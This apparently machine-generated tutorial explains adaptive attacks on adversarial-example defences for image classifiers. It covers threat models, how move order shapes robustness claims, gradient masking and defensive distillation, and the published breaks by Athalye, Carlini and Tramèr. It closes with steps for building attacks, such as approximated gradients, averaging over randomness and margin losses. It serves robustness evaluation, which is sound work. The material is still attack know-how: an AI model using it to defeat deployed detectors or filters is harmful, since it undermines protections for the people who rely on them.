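# Adaptive attacks on heuristic defences, and whether maximin robust regularisers resist them

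## What a claim of robustness says, and why the order of moves matters

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and returns an output, such as a label. An attacker can often alter an input so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong with it, yet the model gets it wrong. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving right answers under such tampering. A defence is anything developers add to improve robustness, such as a different way of training, a filter in front of the model, or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) found that most papers proposing a defence were soon refuted by other researchers, and put much of the blame on how hard it is to test a defence properly.

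An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made one for GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network. They computed which direction of change in each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. That is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, and it changed the network's label for the picture. They argue that this happens because a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum over thousands of inputs, so thousands of tiny changes in the harmful direction add up to a large change in the output.

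Three inputs are enough to see this happen. Take a linear classifier that multiplies three features by the weights (3, −1, 0.5), adds up the products, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. For the input (0.3, 0.1, 0) the score is

$$3 \times 0.3 - 1 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.8,$$

which is positive, and "yes" is the correct answer. Now let an attacker shift each feature by up to 0.2 in either direction. Lowering the first, raising the second and lowering the third gives (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), with a score of 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the answer flips to "no". The attacker simply read the directions off the signs of the weights. A tester who instead shifted the features at random within the same limits would see a wrong answer about once in 576 tries, and might well report that the classifier is 99.8% robust.

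### What the attacker may do

If the attacker can shift each feature by only 0.1, the worst score is 0.35 and the answer doesn't change. So the same classifier, on the same input, is robust at 0.1 but not at 0.2. The word "robust" therefore means very little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change, can observe and wants to achieve. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The official taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by much the same criteria.

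Some attackers will accept any wrong label, while others need a particular one. For example, someone who writes malware wants a detector to label it harmless, and gains nothing if the detector labels a harmless program malicious.

The perturbation set is the set of changes the attacker may make. In image work, this usually means changing no pixel value by more than a small amount, ε. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that few real attackers face such a limit. For example, someone trying to stream a boxing match illegally past an automated copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change rule is very limited, but argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic rules too. That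 seems right, so the rule is useful for showing that a defence fails, though withstanding attacks under it is rather weak evidence that a defence works.

A claim of robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model, its weights and the full details of the defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the answers, sometimes with scores. Grey-box covers the cases in between. A developer who assumes a black-box attacker is relying on secrecy, which tends to leak. In the three-weight classifier, an attacker who sees scores can recover all three weights in four queries by sending the original input and then changing one feature at a time.

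In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to machine learning by treating a defence's design as public and letting the defender keep only small secrets that are easy to replace and that an attacker cannot extract by querying. A fixed random vector added to the model's output does not qualify, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The defender may still draw fresh random numbers for each input, provided the attacker knows their distribution. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box testing has become the most common setting because it allows the strongest attacks and so measures robustness most accurately. A defence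 that survives a white-box attacker also survives a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a claim that is complete once the dataset is named: 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 of its range and the attacker has full white-box access. Anyone can then try to refute the claim, but only with attacks that stay within the stated limits. An attack that changes pixels by 0.1 of their range may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it doesn't refute the claim.

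### Attacks that come after the defence

Athalye and colleagues also supply the standard definition of an adaptive attack. It is built after the defence is completely specified, uses knowledge of that defence, and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, the attacker can start again with knowledge of the new version. Computing time is not a limit unless there is a good reason to make it one. If an attack succeeds equally often on two defences but takes ten seconds per image on one and one second on the other, the one that takes longer to attack is no more robust.

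A static evaluation tests a defence against a fixed set of attacks designed without that defence in mind. It can show that a defence is bad but provides little evidence that one is good, because the attacker needs only one method that works and the defender has to rule out all of them. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences for models that predict how an environment will develop, therefore labels any study with a fixed perturbation and a fixed defence as non-adaptive, and does not count it as evidence about an attacker who knows the defence.

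An attempt at adaptive testing does not guarantee robustness either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen published defences whose designers had all tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Defences for language models have also failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of them and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most, though most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

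### Who moves first

The title of that last paper states the main point, which a small invented table can illustrate. A developer chooses between two defences and an attacker between two attacks. Each makes one choice for the whole test set. The entries give accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
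| Defence 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Defence 2 | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Best defence against the attack | 90% | 80% | |

If the defender commits first, the attacker picks the column that is worse for the defender in the chosen row, which leaves 10% for defence 1 and 20% for defence 2. The defender's best guarantee is therefore 20%. If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the better row in the chosen column, which gives 90% against A and 80% against B. The attacker will therefore choose B, and the defender can reach 80%. The defences and attacks are the same in both cases, so the 60-point difference comes entirely from the order of moves.

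In a static evaluation, the defender moves second. The attacks are in a published collection, so the developers know what they are and can keep adjusting the defence until it scores well. Deployment is more like moving first, because the developers release the defence and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Developers can patch a defence after an attack, but attackers can then study the patched version, so the defender has moved first again.

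Gilmer and colleagues explain why moving second helps the defender so much. Any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. Once the procedure depends on the model, there is no fixed distribution to learn. They trace one cycle of failed defences to confusion between these two kinds of attack. Several groups had built detectors that picked up the statistical traces of known attacks, and Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them.

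Measured gaps can be larger than sixty points. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, alternated attack and defence on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They used the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, with pixel shifts of 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. The attack caused 93.3% errors on the undefended network. Retraining on a mixture of clean and attacked images cut this to 1.1%, but when they recomputed the attack against the retrained network, errors rose to 81.6%. A second round of retraining cut errors on the new attack to 1.0%, but the old attack now caused 90.4%. In a table of these two defences and two attacks, like the one above, a defender who moves second gets at least 98.9% accuracy, while one who moves first can guarantee only 18.4%.

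The same mistake can happen inside a calculation. *Safety Certificates for Systems under Attack via Stackelberg Set Games* (2026) models defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first and the attacker responds after seeing that choice. If an analyst finds the best defender setting separately for each group of attacks, the result may use a different setting for every group, but the real defender has to use one setting against all of them.

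Even the 20% in the table can overstate Defence 2's robustness, because it assumes the attacker uses one attack for the whole test set. A real attacker can use A on some inputs and B on others. Defence 2 withstands A on 20% of inputs and B on 80%, but those inputs may not overlap, so its accuracy against this attacker could be from 0 to 20%. Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that does best on it, then averaging the scores.

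### Hiding the move

A defender who has to move first can still keep part of the move secret by choosing between the defences at random. Let $p$ be the probability of using defence 1. The expected accuracy is $90p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 70p$ per cent against attack A, and $10p + 80(1-p) = 80 - 70p$ per cent against attack B. These are equal at $p = 3/7$, which gives the defender an expected accuracy of 50% against either attack, up from a guaranteed 20% without randomising. The attacker can likewise hold either defence to 50% by tossing a fair coin between A and B, so moving second gives no advantage when both sides can randomise.

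John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this works for every finite table of this kind. Real classifiers and attacks come in infinite variety, and results for that case came later. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, showed that if the attacker faces even a small penalty for attacking, no deterministic classifier and attack are best replies to each other. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, then proved that the gap between the two orders of play closes once the defender may randomise over classifiers, given a bounded loss and mild continuity conditions. Their example has two mirror-image classifiers, each of which an attacker can drive to 100% error. Choosing between them by coin toss lowers the error to 75%, because the attacker has to guess which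 way to push some of the points. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) puts the idea into practice by filling a finite table with published attacks and defences and finding the best mixture by linear programming.

Randomising no longer helps if the attacker can see which defence was drawn. In the table, such an attacker uses B against defence 1 and A against defence 2, so the expected accuracy is (3 × 10 + 4 × 20)/7, or about 15.7%, which is worse than the 20% from committing openly to defence 2.

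Repeated attempts also weaken a randomised defence, even when the draw stays secret. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If a randomised model classifies that input correctly with probability $p$ on each try, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows unless $p$ is 1. In the table's example, an attacker who keeps resubmitting inputs made with attack B will eventually succeed on every input that either defence gets wrong, so accuracy falls to 10% at most. Resubmitting an input to a deterministic model doesn't help the attacker, because the model gives the same answer each time.

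Lucas and colleagues go further and argue that the randomised defences they studied did not owe their robustness to randomness. Their figures mostly support this, but DiffPure is a partial exception. This defence, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, kept 88% accuracy under attack in its random form and 67% with the noise fixed. Alternating between two noise patterns brought it back to 83%. So most of the protection came from the cleaning step, but some variety in the noise probably helped too. Fresh randomness is still a legitimate secret under Kerckhoffs's rule, but anyone whose threat model relies on it should state how many tries the attacker gets.

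### Maximin and minimax

The vocabulary for all this is a trap, because authors differ on whether they count successes or failures. Performance and loss are mirror images: maximising the lowest accuracy is the same as minimising the highest error. With the numbers from the invented table:

| Who commits first | In performance | In loss |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | maximin: 20% accuracy | minimax: 80% error |
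| Attacker | minimax: 80% accuracy | maximin: 20% error |

Without further qualification, a maximin objective means choosing the defence that performs best under the worst allowed attack. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pose the same problem in terms of loss, as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations. Hamm and Mehra also work with losses, but they use "maximin" for the case where the attacker commits first and the defender replies. They describe that scenario as "not very realistic" and use it only as a lower bound on the loss. A "maximin" defence in their sense is therefore the weaker kind, and a reader who assumes the usual meaning will mistake it for the stronger. The player whose choice is on the outside of the formula commits first, so readers can check the formula to see which kind is meant.

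### Three kinds of defence

A heuristic defence stops the attacks that people have tried on it, but nobody has optimised it against the worst allowed attack or proved anything about it. Its good results may come from gradient masking, which degrades the gradients that attackers follow but leaves the fooling inputs in place. A minimax-trained defence is trained on attacks that the developers recompute against the current model at every step. This training aims to approximate the ideal that Mądry and colleagues describe, where the loss is small for every allowed perturbation and so no allowed attack can work. A certified defence comes with a proof that, on a given input, no attack in the perturbation set changes the output.

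## Finding out what a defence relies on

Every defence relies on an assumption and stops protecting the model if that assumption is false. Writing the assumption down is a good first step in judging a claim of robustness, because it shows where to attack. A minimax-trained model relies on the training attack having been about as strong as any the threat model allows. Most heuristic defences rely on the less reliable assumption that attackers will keep searching for fooling inputs the way they do now.

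An attacker starts from an input $x$ that the model $f$ correctly labels $y$, and searches the perturbation set $B(x)$ for a member of

$$F(x) = \{x' \in B(x) : f(x') \neq y\},$$

the set of allowed inputs that fool the model. The model is robust at $x$ only if $F(x)$ is empty. Nobody can try every allowed input, so most attacks follow the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value changes. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient and steps again. A defence can defeat this search by emptying $F(x)$, or by spoiling the gradient and leaving $F(x)$ alone. The attack fails in both cases, so the test score doesn't reveal which one happened.

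The three-weight classifier from the previous section shows how easy the second route is. Multiplying all its weights by 100 changes the score for the original input from 0.8 to 80 and the score for the tampered input from −0.1 to −10. No score changes sign, so the classifier gives the same answer as before on every possible input. Suppose it converts a score $s$ into a probability of "yes" with the usual formula, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. At $s = 80$ the probability differs from 1 by about $2 \times 10^{-35}$, and a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the gap between that probability and 1, so the computed gradient is zero for all three features and the attack never leaves its starting point. An attacker who first divides the score by 100 recovers the gradient and flips the answer as easily as before.

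This is the simplest form of gradient masking. The classifier's decision boundary, the border between inputs it classifies differently, is unchanged.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known early case worked almost exactly like the rescaled classifier, except that its designers took the tiny gradients for a good sign. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, started from the last step of an image classifier, which turns raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities:

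$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, and $T$ is a temperature that is normally 1. Raising $T$ makes the probabilities more even. They trained one network at a high temperature and used its probabilities as labels for a second network of the same shape. A badly written seven might get the label "60% seven, 40% one". They trained the second network at the same high temperature, then set $T$ back to 1 when using the network.

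They argued that every derivative of the output carries a factor of $1/T$, so training at a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Their measurements seemed to support this, with gradients shrinking by factors of up to $10^{30}$. They tested the defence against an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel's *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* reported that the defence also stopped the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. Both attacks were older than the defence, so this was still a static evaluation. The defence relied on the assumption that a small gradient at an input means there are no fooling inputs nearby.

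That same month Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attack had failed. A network that trains with its logits divided by a temperature of 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature is set back to 1. They measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At that size most probabilities round to 0 or 1, and the gradients vanish. Attacks that use the logits directly avoid the rounding but fail because they treat every change in a logit as equally important, a flaw that distillation magnifies. A class whose logit rises from −100 to −90, for example, still has practically no chance of being predicted.

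Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by $T$ before computing gradients and making two smaller changes. The attack then produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they warn that they had tuned it for distilled networks. Dividing all the logits by $T$ doesn't change which is largest, so the inputs it found also fool the distilled network without the division.

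A month later, the same pair's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reported three new attacks, each measuring the size of a change differently. All three succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested. The one-step attack still failed even with the logits divided by $T$, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. An attack can therefore fail for unknown reasons on a model that other attacks break every time. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a modified version.

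### Broken, random and vanishing gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven depended on masked gradients, which suggests that distillation was not an isolated case. They sorted the causes of the masking into three kinds.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because some step in the defence has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with about ten binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel has no effect until the value crosses a threshold and a digit flips, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. But the encoding still follows the pixel value closely, so an attacker can run the real model forwards and use the slope of a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to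 0.031, this attack cut the accuracy of a model defended by the encoding alone from 50% to 0%.

A defence can also make gradients unreliable through randomness. Xie and colleagues' defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one resizing was a poor guide to the next. The strongest attack they tested used a small set of fixed patterns and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and paddings and reduced accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the model in all ten trials.

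Gradients can also vanish or explode, because a very long chain of computation multiplies many small or large factors. This happens in purification defences, which try to clean an image before classifying it. PixelDefend shifts each image towards one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability, on the assumption that adversarial images lie where real images are rare. Its designers reported 46% accuracy and thought it impractical to attack through the whole chain. Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

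They also tested the assumption itself, on a similar defence called Defense-GAN. If the generator can produce fooling images of its own, even a perfect purifier would leave them unchanged. They found such images, which needed an average distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a model with no defence. The actual purifier was imperfect and changed these images enough to spoil the attack, so they used a second, less successful attack, which left accuracy at 55%.

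| Defence | Images | What it relied on | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | A staircase with no usable slope | 0% |
| Cropping, compression and patching of images | ImageNet | Steps with no slope, some of them random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
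| Detector based on nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial images having unusual neighbours | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | A long purification step | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | A long purification step | 55% |
| Minimax training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | The strength of the training attack | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Attacks made against an earlier model | 15% |

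Athalye and colleagues count the first six as complete breaks and Defense-GAN as a partial one. They could not refute the claims for the last two. The rows aren't a ranking, because the datasets and the permitted changes differ.

A defence's gradients can be useless to an attacker even if its code contains no step functions or random numbers. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes models with a smooth denoising stage in front that doesn't obviously obstruct gradients. These models scored 80–90% accuracy under a standard gradient attack, yet they were still fully breakable.

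### Detectors, secrets and old attacks

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. They assume that all fooling inputs share some measurable oddity. But designers identify this oddity from known attacks, and it may be specific to those attacks.

The nearest-neighbour detector in the table was not meant as a defence, but its designers had tried to evade it and reported 0% success. Athalye and colleagues found that the gradient of the detector's score misdirected the search for images that would evade it. They then ignored the detector and made images that the classifier misclassified with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of untouched images.

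Roth and colleagues' 2019 detector, one of the thirteen defences in the study by Tramèr and colleagues, adds random noise to an image and checks how far the logits move. It assumes that adversarial images are more fragile than natural ones. Existing attacks tend to produce images that are either abnormally close to the decision boundary, and so fragile, or classified with abnormally high confidence, and the detector flags both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues took an ordinary image from a different class and altered the input until its logits matched that image's. The altered input was therefore classified about as confidently and stably as a natural image. After they also adjusted the attack for the noise, the detection rate fell from the reported 71.4% to 0%, and the classifier was wrong every time.

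Other defences assume that the attacker doesn't know something. The designers of the image transformations in the table thought the attacker's ignorance of the random choices was "particularly crucial", but knowing their distribution was enough to defeat the defence. A defender can also hide the whole model, but an attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real target. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reproduces an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which images made to fool four networks left a fifth, which the attack had not used, with at most 6% accuracy. The changes to the images were fairly large and none of the five networks had a defence, so this is closer to an upper limit on how well attacks transfer than to a typical result. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) applies the idea to purifiers.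 These cut the average success rate of a standard gradient attack to 25.7%, but images optimised against one well-chosen purifier also worked against others in the same family, so keeping the choice of purifier secret gives less protection than it appears to.

Training on a fixed set of old attacks depends on the least reliable assumption, that future attacks will resemble past ones. Hamm and Mehra's retrained digit classifier, described in the previous section, failed as soon as they recomputed the attack.

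Cascade adversarial training, in the last row of the table, is a milder case. Its designers trained a model on strong attacks made against another model, along with one-step attacks. They then tested it with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015. The claim held up because it was modest compared with the result for the model of Mądry and colleagues, which was trained on freshly computed attacks throughout and kept over 70% accuracy at the same limit.

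Generating fresh attacks during training helps little if the attacks are weak. Combining thermometer encoding with minimax training gave a reported accuracy of 80% under perturbations of size 0.031, but the encoding weakened the attack used in training. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%, well below what minimax training achieves without the encoding.

### Thirteen defences after the warning

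By 2020 designers knew all this, and most of them were testing their defences with attacks meant to be adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues bypassed thirteen defences from three leading conferences. In their summary they describe all thirteen as attempts at adaptive evaluation, but in their case studies they found no adaptive test in two of the papers and no explicit one in a third. The other tests were serious, and the ways they went wrong are instructive.

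k-Winners-Take-All masked gradients on purpose. It kept only the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image could switch the whole pattern and make the loss jump. The defence relied on the assumption that an attacker without useful gradients has no effective alternative. The only gradient-free attacks in its evaluation were transfer attacks made on a separately trained copy, and two networks with the same design can differ greatly in their internal workings. Nobody had tried an attack that repeatedly queried the defended model itself. Tramèr and colleagues did this, smoothing out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell from 13.1% to 0% for the basic version and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the version that also used minimax training. Minimax training alone keeps over 40% on a network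 of that design, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed almost all the robustness that minimax training provides.

Another defence, Ensemble Diversity, had no obvious masking. It trained several networks together with a penalty that encouraged them to disagree about the wrong classes, on the assumption that a change that fools one network won't fool the rest. The paper listed many attacks, but several were closely related, and the main ones stopped after ten steps. The reported accuracy was 48.4%, with pixel changes of up to 0.01. Tripling the step size alone brought it to 26%, and running for 250 steps brought it to 10%, so nearly four-fifths of the apparent robustness came from stopping the attacks too early. Repeating the attack three times lowered accuracy to 7%, and a different type of attack reduced it to zero.

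Asymmetrical Adversarial Training is the hardest of the thirteen defences to criticise. Tramèr and colleagues write that "the authors seemed to have done everything right", and they expected it to hold. The defence has one detector per class, each trained on attacks. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a class and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image, so an attacker needs to fool the classifier and only one detector. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors. That might not be the score of the detector for the class the classifier picked, so the attack wasted part of the small change it was allowed to make to the image. Aiming at one class at a time cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. In a second version, which uses the detectors as the classifier, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%.

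A defence described as "broken" can still keep some accuracy under attack, as that 37% shows. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that the original tests were inadequate, which did not require reducing accuracy to zero. The accuracy of Mixup Inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57% under its designers' adaptive attack to 43.9% under the new one. The underlying model had scored 42.5% without blending, so the new attack removed nearly all of the gain from blending and left the robustness the model already had. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed the results, so mistakes in the attacks are unlikely to explain them.

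### Whether the pattern has continued

A more recent defence had evidence in its favour that looked convincing but was misleading. In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", which makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several depths of one network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax that stops any one layer from dominating the result. It did well against AutoAttack, a widely used package of standard attacks. When researchers searched for image changes that would make the model answer "cat", the changes looked like parts of a cat, as they had in robust models.

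Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained it with the released code and got 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They then strengthened the attack one piece at a time:

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| Plain gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, made on a copy that averages the votes | 32.6% |
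| Also averaging over the randomness | 27.5% |
| Further tuning | 11.3% |

The big drop in the third row shows that CrossMax was mainly hiding the gradient. If it had made the model robust, images made against a copy without CrossMax should have failed on the full model. Instead, they worked better than images made against the full model directly. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best attacks cut accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%. These figures come from only 100 test images each, so they are uncertain by a few points, but by far less than fifty.

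The first version of the attackers' report had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the bug, and the figures above are the corrected ones.

Purification has had the same problem since PixelDefend, although the generative models have become more elaborate. Some newer purifiers run a small optimisation on every image. According to *TARO* (2026), a tester who leaves out part of the calculation through that optimisation gets an incomplete gradient, and the defence then looks robust by accident. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) similarly criticises approximate gradients, which testers had used because exact ones took too much memory, and offers a way to compute exact gradients without storing the whole chain of calculations.

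Gradient masking can occur in networks with no added defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined networks that read marks on voting papers and found that some were so confident that their gradients came out as zero, for the same numerical reasons as in distillation. A standard attack would have made these networks look safe, but using a different loss function solved the problem.

*Keep It Real* (2025), by contrast, found some resistance to adaptive attacks in defences that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An older compression model relied on gradient masking and failed against these attacks, but two models that produce highly realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. Attacks using the true gradient were the strongest or nearly so, as expected if the gradient were sound. At the largest changes tested, though, an approximate gradient sometimes did better than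 the true one, which suggests some masking. These two defences look better than most of their predecessors, but their robustness is not settled.

### Whether the sample is fair

All this evidence comes from researchers who set out to break defences. They might pick defences that look weak, and failed attacks make less interesting papers. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, note that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so published attacks tend to report many breaks at once. That gives attackers a reason to choose only defences they expect to break. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that the field has grown sceptical of new defences while judging attack papers less strictly.

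How much this matters depends on how each study chose its targets. Carlini and Wagner attacked one well-known defence, so their result doesn't show how often others fail. Zhang and colleagues also attacked one defence, which they chose because it seemed unusually promising.

Athalye and colleagues included every uncertified defence at the conference that claimed white-box robustness. They left out two defences that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. They also added the nearest-neighbour detector, which was never meant as a defence, and without it the count is six out of eight. The selection objection is therefore very weak for that conference in that year, but nine defences are too few to generalise from confidently. If the nine were a random draw from all similar defences, the result would be compatible with a true rate of masking anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

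Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences deliberately. Each had to have been accepted at a major conference and to illustrate some idea clearly, and when they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they took only one. They chose some defences for looking strong, and k-Winners-Take-All because its success would have contradicted the accepted view of masking. They published results for every defence they had selected, so they did not drop any they failed to break. If the sample had been random, breaking all thirteen would be strong evidence that few defences are sound. Even if a fifth were sound, the chance of drawing none of them would be only $0.8^{13}$, or about 5%. Because the sample wasn't random, that calculation doesn't apply, and "13 out of 13" can't be read as a failure rate for defences in general. The result does show that peer review and the designers' own adaptive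 tests let through many defences that don't work, including some that experts expected to survive.

*AutoAdvExBench* comes closest to selecting defences without regard to which ones attackers prefer to target. Its builders started with 612,495 papers posted online over ten years, filtered them down to 1,652 that might propose a defence, and ended with 46 whose code they could run. They dropped near-duplicates and anything that wouldn't install, but did not select for weakness. Language-model agents then tried to break the defences without human help. The best single agent succeeded on 21% of the real research code, and a later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports 37% for a combination of agents. These figures are better evidence about the agents than about the defences, because the agents missed some defences that people had already broken, and the builders warn that a success may reflect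 a simplified copy of the defence or poor settings.

They also count just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work had shown to be ineffective, about 2% of the 1,652 candidate papers. Many of the 1,652 are probably false hits, but most proposed defences have clearly never been attacked by a determined outsider. So the objection is right about rates, and nobody knows what share of all heuristic defences would fail.

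The argument from selection is much weaker against any particular break. A successful attack produces images, and anyone with the model can check whether they stay within the limits and get the wrong label. Fort ran this check and caught an error. Selection also can't explain why so many breaks share the same few causes, or why the gradient reappears once the attacker removes the part that hid it. Someone assessing a new defence therefore has little use for an average failure rate. They learn more by checking whether the defence contains one of these mechanisms, and whether it keeps its accuracy when an attacker works around that mechanism.

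## Building and checking an adaptive attack

An evaluator has to build an attack for the specific defence and then check that the attack works. For image classifiers, in a fairly settled order, the evaluator writes the whole defence as one function, chooses a loss, finds a usable gradient or does without one, averages over any randomness, tunes the search and verifies the results. These steps don't require much invention. Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences they studied with published techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried.

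### Writing the defence as one function

A typical defence has a preprocessor $g$ that cleans the image, a classifier $f$, and perhaps a detector that computes a suspicion score $d(x)$. An adaptive attack should target the whole chain, which returns "reject" if $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and $f(g(x))$ otherwise. An attack on $f$ alone may produce changes that $g$ removes.

The evaluator should take this function from the code, because the paper may describe something slightly different. One of the thirteen defences passed its outputs through $\log(\exp(y))$, apparently by accident. Mathematically, this returns $y$ unchanged, but in floating-point arithmetic it makes the gradients unstable. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence just by deleting this step.

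### Choosing the loss

Most attacks start with cross-entropy, the loss that developers use to train classifiers. It equals $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class $y$. It is a slightly wrong target for an attacker because an image with a higher loss is not always the one that the model misclassifies. Suppose the model gives one altered image the probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and another (0.45, 0.55, 0), with the correct class first. Cross-entropy is higher for the first image (0.92 against 0.80), but the model misclassifies only the second.

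A safer choice is the margin between the correct class's logit and the highest of the others:

$$m(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x).$$

The model gives a wrong label when the margin $m(x)$ falls below zero, so a lower margin always means the attacker is closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values (or lower ones, for a margin) always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if the search finds the best possible value. If there is a detector, the attacker also needs $d(x) - \tau$ to be at most zero, so one consistent loss is the larger of $m(x)$ and $d(x) - \tau$. This loss can be awkward to optimise, and Tramèr and colleagues advise against adding extra terms unless a simpler attack has failed.

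The margin still depends on the scale of the logits, which a defence can inflate, as defensive distillation did. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed this dependence by dividing by another difference of logits:

$$\text{DLR}(x) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The attacker tries to raise this loss. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% accuracy on clean images kept 79.7% under a cross-entropy attack, which made it look almost immune. With the new loss, accuracy fell to 44.5%.

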